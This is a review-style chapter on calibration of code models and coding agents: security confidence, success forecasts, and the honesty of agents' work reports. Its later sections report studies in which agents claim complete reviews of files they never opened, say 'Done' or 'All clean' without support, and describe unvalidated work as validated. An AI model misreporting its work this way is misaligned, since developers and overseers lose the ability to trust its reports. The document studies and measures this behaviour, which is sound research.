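Code can pass every ordinary test and still have a security flaw, which makes misplaced confidence more dangerous. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 12,000 programs each for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. They counted a program as secure if it passed its functional tests and no test attack succeeded.

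| Model | Secure programs | ECE of stated confidence | Insecure programs with confidence of 80% or more, as a share of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.46 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 0.25 | 18% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.41 | 38% |

At least 71% of GPT-4o-mini's high-confidence programs were insecure. Siddiq and colleagues read the last column as if the figure were a third, but that column is a share of all programs, not of high-confidence ones. The 71% assumes that every secure program had a confidence of at least 80%, which makes the high-confidence group as large as it could be, at 48% of all programs. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen.

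Part of this overconfidence comes from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but Siddiq and colleagues counted code that failed those tests as insecure. A model could therefore answer the question sensibly and still look overconfident. When they kept only programs that passed the functional tests, the ECE fell by 31–39%, so most of the error remained.

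The paper also concludes that models estimate security better than functional correctness, since the ECE for security was lower for all three models. It contains two inconsistent sets of security figures, though the ordering is the same in both. But a lower ECE doesn't show that the models could distinguish secure programs from insecure ones. They may just have stated lower confidence about security, which suits a test where few programs are secure.

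When GPT-4o-mini had to list possible vulnerabilities before stating its confidence, with randomness set high, its average confidence came within three percentage points of its 12% success rate. But its Brier score was 0.12, no better than the 0.11 it would have got by always stating 12%.

Confidence was least reliable on patches for real projects. Siddiq and colleagues gave the models 125 known vulnerabilities to fix, each with up to 50,000 tokens of the surrounding code. About 16% of GPT-4o-mini's patches were secure, much the same as before. But 83% of all its patches were insecure and had a stated confidence of at least 80%, which includes nearly every insecure patch it wrote. Many patches failed because the project no longer built. Among those that did build, the ECE was still 0.50 or higher for all three models. Fixing an existing flaw is a different job from writing a new function,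 so the size of the project may not be the only reason confidence was less reliable here.

### Larger and newer models

Much of the evidence so far comes from small or old models, partly because researchers need access to token probabilities. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models closer to the frontier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-4o solved 56% of 1,055 Python contest problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91%. The table shows the AUROC of three signals on those problems.

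| Signal | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, geometric mean | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Lowest token probability in the program | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Share of ten other attempts that behave the same way | 0.86 | 0.83 |

For Gemini, the probability of the least likely token was a much better indicator of whether the code was right than the average over the whole program. This would make sense if mistakes often occur at one uncertain point. For GPT-4o, the choice between the two measures made little difference.

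The last signal was the best of the three for both models. Bouchard and colleagues had the model write one program and then ten more with random sampling. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each of the ten would give the same outputs as the first for all valid inputs. If seven would, the confidence is 0.7. Methods of this kind had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and problem set, beating stated confidence, the probability of "True" and the token probabilities.

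These results are much better than those for the small open models, where signals based on the similarity of repeated attempts stayed below 0.64. Comparing what programs do, rather than how their text looks, is probably part of the reason. The mix of problems may also contribute, because contest problems range from very easy to very hard, and a signal that only detects hard problems will do well on such a mix.

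Agreement is not strictly a self-assessment, since nobody asks the model about its answer. It requires ten extra programs and several comparisons, and it fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's experiments, CodeLlama failed all 50 attempts at about 90 of 378 problems. If its wrong programs for such a problem behave alike, the method will give them high confidence.

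At least some recent models state their confidence more accurately than earlier ones, but the clearest evidence again comes from outside programming. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested frontier models on a private set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but not always with newer models.

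It is not known whether Opus would be as cautious about its own code. One reason to doubt it is that GPT-5.1 stated "high" confidence in every verdict, right or wrong, in the vulnerability tests in the previous section. Developers may be able to train models to state their confidence more accurately. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attempts this with the small model Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code. For the strongest current models, most measurements of confidence in programming cover agents estimating their success on whole tasks rather than models that have just written a single function.

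## Can coding agents tell whether they will succeed or have succeeded?

A coding agent may read dozens of files, edit several of them and run commands for a quarter of an hour before it returns anything. A developer would like a forecast of its success at the start, to decide whether to delegate the job, and an accurate report at the end, to decide what to check. Researchers have tested both and found that the forecasts are nearly always too high and that the final reports may describe work the agent never did.

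### Forecasts for short tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench. The models attempted the tasks separately, so the researchers could compare each forecast with the result. They switched reasoning off because a reasoning model can work out a whole solution before it gives its estimate, and it would then be assessing that solution instead of forecasting. However, developers seldom use reasoning models with reasoning switched off.

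Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones, with an AUROC above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Newer and larger models were not generally better forecasters. Only the Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, and they also seemed to get better at telling easier tasks from harder ones. But they started out poor at this, and most were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

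### Nine offers of paid work

Overconfidence matters most when failure has a penalty, so Barkan and colleagues offered models the same tasks as contracts. A model received nine offers in a row, and for each one it estimated its chance of success before accepting or declining. If it accepted, it had to do the task, and it earned a dollar for success or lost a dollar for failure. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the prompt so the model could learn from them. The researchers ran 512 sequences and chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one.

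Let $a_R$ be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts, and $a_W$ the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per offer, in dollars, is then

$$\text{Profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_R - \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_W$$

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining everything. A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per offer.

Under this formula, a good ranking is not enough to earn money. Model (c) in the first section stated 0.95 confidence in its right answers and 0.85 in its wrong ones. Both numbers are above one half, so if it forecast contracts the same way, it would accept them all and earn nothing. If it subtracted 0.4 from every estimate, it would accept only the solvable tasks and earn the full 50 cents, but its AUROC would not change.

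Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in roughly this way. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, which suggests it had also become more risk-averse. GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned far more on the ninth offer than on the first, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average estimate fell to 50%, however many times it had failed.

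Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that the poor results therefore came from the estimates. Their test of rationality is lenient because they inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions. With only two possible outcomes, the test comes close to checking that a model accepts a job when its estimate is above some cut-off and declines when it is below. The result is still useful because it shows that the models' choices closely followed their estimates, and a model's stated confidence need not have any connection with what it does next.

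### Estimates that change during the work

An agent learns about a task as it works, so its estimates of whether it will succeed should improve. The researchers expected this and tested it on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. Ten OpenAI and Claude models each had up to 70 tool calls per task, where a tool call is a single action such as opening a file or running a command. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its answer.

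All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Just four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submission than at the first step: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. The models that reasoned did no better than the others.

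The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early in a task and then fell below where it had started. At first, their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, which separated the two groups. But their confidence on the failed tasks kept rising, so the gap closed again. Several of the models recovered some of the lost discrimination when they had to reflect on their submitted answers.

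### A second copy as the forecaster

Kaddour's team tested newer agents on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes an average of 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model did each task, and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. The second copy saw either the project before any work had begun, a partial record of the work, or the finished patch.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
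|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

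The brackets hold 95% intervals, which Kaddour and colleagues do not give for Gemini's first two AUROC figures.

Every average estimate in the table is far above the share of tasks the model solved. In all nine cases, the copy would have got a better Brier score by always stating the model's true success rate. Claude came closest after a search for bugs, with a score of 0.26, compared with 0.20 for always stating the true rate.

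More strangely, the researchers note, the copies seemed to tell success from failure better before the work than after it, when they could see the patch. They suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. On a task about a dark-mode setting in the qutebrowser browser, a copy gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would have to know the exact name of a Chromium setting. After seeing the patch, which in fact failed, a copy gave 82% because the logic "seems sound".

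That explanation is believable for one case, but the general result is weak. The differences are four, two and nine points, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Even if seeing the patch made no difference, all three models would differ in the same direction by chance one time in four. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, four models were better at telling success from failure after the work than before it. It is safer to conclude that the finished patch helped these reviewers surprisingly little.

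The agents' average confidence fell during the run both on tasks they went on to solve and on tasks they failed, so a drop was not in itself a sign of failure. Between the first quarter of the run and the third quarter, it fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude's fell slightly further on the tasks it solved, by 46 points compared with 38 on the others. A developer who stopped the runs in which Claude lost the most confidence would therefore have stopped a disproportionate share of the successful ones. Gemini's estimates became somewhat better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same period. With only 22 successes, though, a standard approximation puts the interval for 0.64 at about 0.50, which is chance, to 0.78.

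Oddly, these agents lost confidence as they worked, while the Sonnet models in the earlier experiment gained it. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the Sonnet models rated their own work while doing it. Here, a second copy of the model read the unfinished record of another copy's work, and its prompt told it to consider signs of confusion. That prompt could lower the estimates whether or not the work was going badly.

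### Asking an agent to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewing copy to find problems in the patch before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence for all three models. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The copies gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the failing patches with the ordinary prompt and to 45% with the bug-finding prompt.

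In one task, the agent had to make a website for book lovers return an extra identifier. Its patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the new field before it reached the user, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Reviews that looked for bugs cost an average of 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for ordinary reviews.

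Like the sceptical prompts for verdicts, this one may only have made the reviewer stricter. When most patches fail, any prompt that lowers every estimate will improve calibration. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by measuring how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches:

| | Fall on working patches | Fall on failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
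| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates for passing and failing patches alike. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates would have improved its calibration more, reducing the ECE to 0.01, although always predicting 35% would score about as well. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failing patches than for passing ones, as they should if the models were finding real bugs. But the difference was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and 0.09), so the prompt may have added information for these two, but a larger experiment would be needed to confirm it.

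Agreement among models from different companies was a poor reason for confidence under either prompt. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, because they were mostly predictions of success. After the search for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to an agent judging its own work. The reviewer was a separate instance of the model, so it did not have the working agent's memory of what it had tried and why. It also could not run any code, because the researchers did not want it to see test results. An agent that has just watched its tests fail knows something that this reviewer could not. Running code would probably help without solving the problem, since the Claude reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study could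 run tests and still accepted many wrong patches. (GPT also gave its own patches higher ratings than Gemini's, but all the pairings that the researchers tried were overconfident.)

### Claims about work that never happened

An agent that reports "the bug is fixed" after its tests pass may be wrong, but it has some evidence for the claim, and better calibration would help it avoid this kind of mistake. Calibration matters less when an agent says it read a file it never opened. The agent has no basis for that claim and nothing to estimate, since it only has to report what its list of commands shows. Such a false claim need not be an attempt to deceive. Reports on finished reviews often say that the reviewer read everything, so a model may write this because it is a likely continuation of the text.

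Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model did each job 20 times. The files were always few enough for the model to take in at once, and the researchers asked the agent in the prompt to say how it had scoped its review.

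The researchers then checked the agent's commands against its report. They counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file appeared in a command's output. This standard is generous, since an agent could meet it after seeing one line of a thousand-line file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the report's statements about coverage.

In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed a complete review in 409 of these and did not mention the gap in another 213. In the remaining 152, about a fifth, it admitted that the review was incomplete. The table shows six of the models.

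| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |

Gemini refused the three jobs that involved code, so its figures come from 40 runs on the other two.

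When Grok's review was incomplete, its report mostly failed to mention this, which is as misleading as an explicit false claim when the prompt has asked about scope. Counting both omissions and false claims, Grok's report was misleading in 76% of its incomplete reviews and Opus 5's in 59%. Counting only explicit false claims would make Grok look like the most honest of these models. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

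Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to see whether leaving files unread mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These figures combine different models and jobs of varying difficulty, so unread files may not explain the whole gap. But agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to recognise it, and only 2% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

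Some agents delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are copies that work separately and report back. In an additional experiment with six Claude and GPT models, requiring delegation made complete reviews more common. However, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. Delegation also makes it harder to distinguish a mistaken belief from a baseless claim, because an agent may repeat a subagent's false report in good faith. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

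The rates should not be applied to ordinary work. The researchers deliberately made the tasks long and intricate, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and refined them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

### False claims in everyday work

For ordinary work there is Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, who used recorded conversations between developers and agents on public projects. They first looked for cases in which a developer challenged a report and the agent then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven types within four categories:

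| Category | Claims | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | A required part was missing (110); the code failed under a condition it was supposed to handle (71); a partial result served as proof that everything worked (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | Wrong result of a check (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong quantity (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect rule (17) |
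| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | Evidence from the wrong object (13), the wrong version (12) or the wrong source (3) |

(Some claims belong to more than one type.)

Agents made most of these claims after doing real work. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the developer's pull request still showed conflicts. Another agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging at startup, ran it with a stand-in for the real services, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the developer that it would now start normally. The plugin hung on the next try, and the test had not shown that it would start with the real services.

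Other claims had much less evidence to support them. One agent ran a tool that checks code for errors but kept only the output lines containing "Checked", which removed the result of the check. It then reported "All clean". The remaining line showed only that the tool had examined 236 files, and the tool can print the same line when it finds errors. A later run found a formatting error.

Only 4% of the claims are false accounts of an action, which seems inconsistent with the unopened files in the previous experiment. At least part of the difference comes from the method, which captures only what a developer noticed and an agent admitted. A hanging plugin is far easier for a developer to notice than an unopened file.

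To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues also randomly sampled 435 work reports, whether or not anyone had complained. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. They count a claim as unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, so the figure includes statements that might be true. The paper's accuracy figures imply that 484 of the 2,356 individual claims used to test a detector were unfaithful, or about one in five. The conversations came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so their agents may not be typical.

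The detector used GPT-6 Astra, which received the report and the record of the work up to that point, along with checks based on the eleven types. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model had only a plain request to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers warn that their own annotations may share some of the detector's errors. Still, the evidence against most of these claims was evidently in the record before the agent wrote its report, so the agent could have avoided them without predicting anything or running another test.

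When a developer objected to an agent's claim, resolving the objection typically took three more messages from the developer and between five and six minutes of recorded agent time. Sometimes the agent only had to correct a number, and sometimes it had to finish work it had already reported as finished.

### When an agent admits failure

If claims of success are unreliable, admissions of failure might be more trustworthy. The evidence for this comes from Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, who had coding agents build or improve other AI agents, for example one that translates scientific papers. The coding agents could try out their work on a few visible cases, and the researchers then scored it on hidden ones. Afterwards they compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with the records of the work:

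| | Reports | Contradicted by the agent's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both visible cases, but it submitted a program that differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as complete and validated, and said that every citation resolved. In the feedback it received one round earlier, both visible cases had scored 5 out of 100, with no matching citations.

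All nine contradicted reports were claims of completion. If the nine had been spread at random over all 61 reports, this would have happened less than 2% of the time, so the pattern is probably real. It arises partly because an agent that admits failure asserts less that a record could contradict. With only 21 admissions, the true rate of contradicted admissions could still be as high as 13%. Even so, a developer has good reason to believe an admission of failure and to check a claim of completion.

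The other 31 claims of completion were not necessarily correct. Wang and colleagues counted a report as unsupported only if the agent's own records contradicted it, so failing the hidden cases was not enough. Such failures were common. Eleven of the runs that built an agent from scratch ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. An agent that has just seen such a high visible score has some basis for reporting success, even though it is badly mistaken. Checking reports against records would catch the nine unsupported claims but miss these mistakes, which only new tests can expose.

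### Are false completion claims becoming rarer?

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what went wrong. Some cards now cover models' false claims to have finished a task. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures such claims in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours seen in coding.

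The most encouraging figure comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, as relayed by Digital Applied (2026), a company that publishes guides to AI products. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's test of this kind, the model has to summarise the record of a coding session containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as a test that did not pass. Claude Opus 4.8, released before Fable 5, had already reached 3.7%, so there was no further progress between those two models. Because Sonnet and Fable are different lines of model, the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall from 65.2% is due to newer training.

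Fable 5 nevertheless falsely claimed a full review in 39% of its runs in the experiment with unopened files. The two results are compatible if the tests measure different things. An agent can summarize a failed test honestly by repeating the message in the record. No message marks a file that the agent never opened, so it has to notice the omission by comparing what it did with what it was supposed to do. In the experiment with unopened files, Fable 5 also had to do the whole review itself first, whereas Anthropic supplied a finished record.

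Outside measurements of the other companies' models are less encouraging. When the three GPT-5.6 models left a review incomplete, their reports were misleading 94% of the time, although OpenAI had begun rewarding honest admissions of failure in training before it released these models. The figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 85%, but it covers only two of the jobs.

A model can also improve in one kind of honesty without improving in others. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This differs from ordinary overconfidence, where a model misjudges its own chances, because Anthropic believes the model was less certain than it sounded. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall.

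Evidence from daily use doesn't clearly show whether agents are reporting their work more accurately over time. In an earlier analysis of developers' sessions, cited by Yang and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of agents' misbehaviour. This could mean that agents misreport their work more often, or that other kinds of misbehaviour have declined faster.

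## Why are models overconfident, and can training change it?

Researchers have proposed several causes for overconfidence, and more than one can operate at once. They have tested some by changing how a model is trained and measuring how its confidence changes. These experiments have shown that confidence is affected by the reward and by the models that stand in for human judges. The other proposed causes, missing knowledge and pretraining on likely text, are supported only by theory and correlations.

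### Knowledge that is missing twice

A model that lacks the right definition when it answers a question still lacks it when it checks its answer. ChatGPT, for example, treated an "error" as a crash. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that are rarer in their training text. Its own tests found that models treat invented concepts much like rare real ones.

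If models can't detect gaps in their knowledge, they should be most overconfident on unfamiliar material. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested this by giving six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than about Python and JavaScript, and weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones.

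Some of this may be arithmetic. A model that states 90% for every language is overconfident by 5 points where it gets 85% right and by 50 points where it gets 40% right. The pattern therefore shows only that confidence falls less than accuracy does, and the paper notes that the effect may be purely statistical. A better test would supply the missing definition and check whether the model's confidence in its wrong answers drops. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because models in the word-list experiment misjudged words even when given the rule.

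### Likely text and working programs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. This stage doesn't run the programs in that text, so the model learns which code is common but doesn't directly learn which code works.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and asks for them to be sorted. Any language model can do this by accepting the statements to which it gives more than some threshold probability. The researchers prove that a model that sorts badly must also write errors:

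$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. Sorting is hardest for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern separates the right date from 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The argument order of an obscure library function is similarly arbitrary.

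This explains why models make mistakes, but not why they are overconfident. Pretraining should reduce overconfidence, because if a model gives too much probability to a group of statements, lowering that probability improves its predictions. GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning.

On a multiple-choice question, the next token is the answer, so its probability is the probability of that answer. This isn't true of a program, so pretraining is a plausible reason why token probabilities are such a poor guide to whether code works.

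Models can overstate their confidence after pretraining alone. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Qwen2.5 with no training beyond pretraining to answer questions and state its confidence. It got 40% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53.

### The incentive to guess

After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a chance $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p$ for answering and 0 for writing "I don't know", so guessing gets a higher average reward whenever the model has any chance of being right.

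Tests of finished models have the same flaw. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. One of these is SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or fails. The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

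$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. For a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. This is a proposal, and the paper does not train a model on it.

Guessing is also different from overconfidence. Right-or-wrong scoring gives an answer the same reward whether the model adds "30% sure" or "certain". Because the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, only experiments can show how training affects it.

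Results so far disagree on whether training with a right-or-wrong reward makes models more overconfident. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with this reward on questions about short texts, then tested it on six other sets of questions. Its accuracy there barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Its Brier score was also 0.46 and its AUROC was 0.50, which is what it would have got by stating 100% confidence every time. This model had not been trained to state its confidence, so the researchers added an unfinished sentence to its reply for it to complete with a number. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, the same kind of reward made Qwen3-8B less overconfident about code. Its ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.182, while its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 58.1%.

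The training algorithm can also make models overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of chance events, with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Models trained with GRPO, a popular algorithm, became highly overconfident, while two other algorithms with the same reward produced well-calibrated models. The researchers traced the difference to one step, in which GRPO compares several predictions for the same case and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation.

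A simplified calculation shows why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and the model's predictions are all close to 0.8. When the event happens, the logarithmic reward pulls the predictions up with a strength of 1/0.8 = 1.25. When it doesn't, the reward pulls them down with a strength of 1/0.2 = 5. On average the pulls balance, since 0.8 × 1.25 and 0.2 × 5 both equal 1. The division makes every pull equally strong, so the average upward pull exceeds the downward one by 0.8 to 0.2 and the predictions rise towards 1.

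In that experiment, all the predictions in a group were about the same event. A model's attempts at a programming task can differ in whether they work, so the effect may be different for code.

### Reward models that prefer assurance

Companies also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident-sounding answers, the language model will learn to sound confident.

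Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer answers that state high confidence. They took two copies of an existing answer and added a random confidence score to the end of each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the original data marked the answer as the worse of its pair.

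The researchers then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with the corrected reward model had an ECE 6.4 points lower than one trained in the standard way, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Asking the model for its confidence during training, without correcting the reward model, helped less. The bias in the reward model is therefore a cause of overconfidence, at least for the questions and mathematics in these tests, which included no programming.

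It is less clear that human raters are to blame. The experiment measured what reward models prefer, and their training data seldom contains stated confidences, so people may never have expressed this preference. (Instruction tuning, too, raised open code models' confidence in failing programs.)

### Paying for honest confidence

If the reward ignores confidence, an obvious remedy is to include it. RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, has the model write an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that score.

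Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. With probability $p$ the squared error is $(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it is $q^2$, so the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 if it reports 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims certainty. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, an honest model also gets a higher reward by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right.

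The second property is easy to lose. If the reward were only the negative squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Keeping the reward for correctness but replacing the squared error with the logarithmic penalty doesn't solve this. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct, stated with 10% confidence, would get an average reward of about -0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would get 0. With these weights, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher average reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

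Another drawback of RLCR is that it rewards a model less for improving on problems it nearly always fails. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under ordinary scoring, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

On questions like those used in training, RLCR lowered ECE to 0.03, from 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1% against 63.0%). AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the skill score was still only about 0.1. Asking the ordinary model for the same written analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

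On the six unfamiliar sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21, which is less than half the ordinary model's 0.46 but still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

### Reading confidence from two tokens

None of those tests involved code, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* compares RLCR with a new method, CREDO, on coding tasks. It argues that having models write their confidence as a number causes two problems. Models keep reusing the same few numbers, so right and wrong answers end up with the same confidence. The model also samples the number from its token probabilities, so training can reward or penalise the sampled number but can't adjust it directly.

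CREDO adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written a solution and an analysis of its doubts, CREDO measures how likely each token is to come next. The confidence score is the "high" token's probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities. It is calculated like the normalized probability of "True" in the first section, but here the researchers train it. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can move it directly towards a target.

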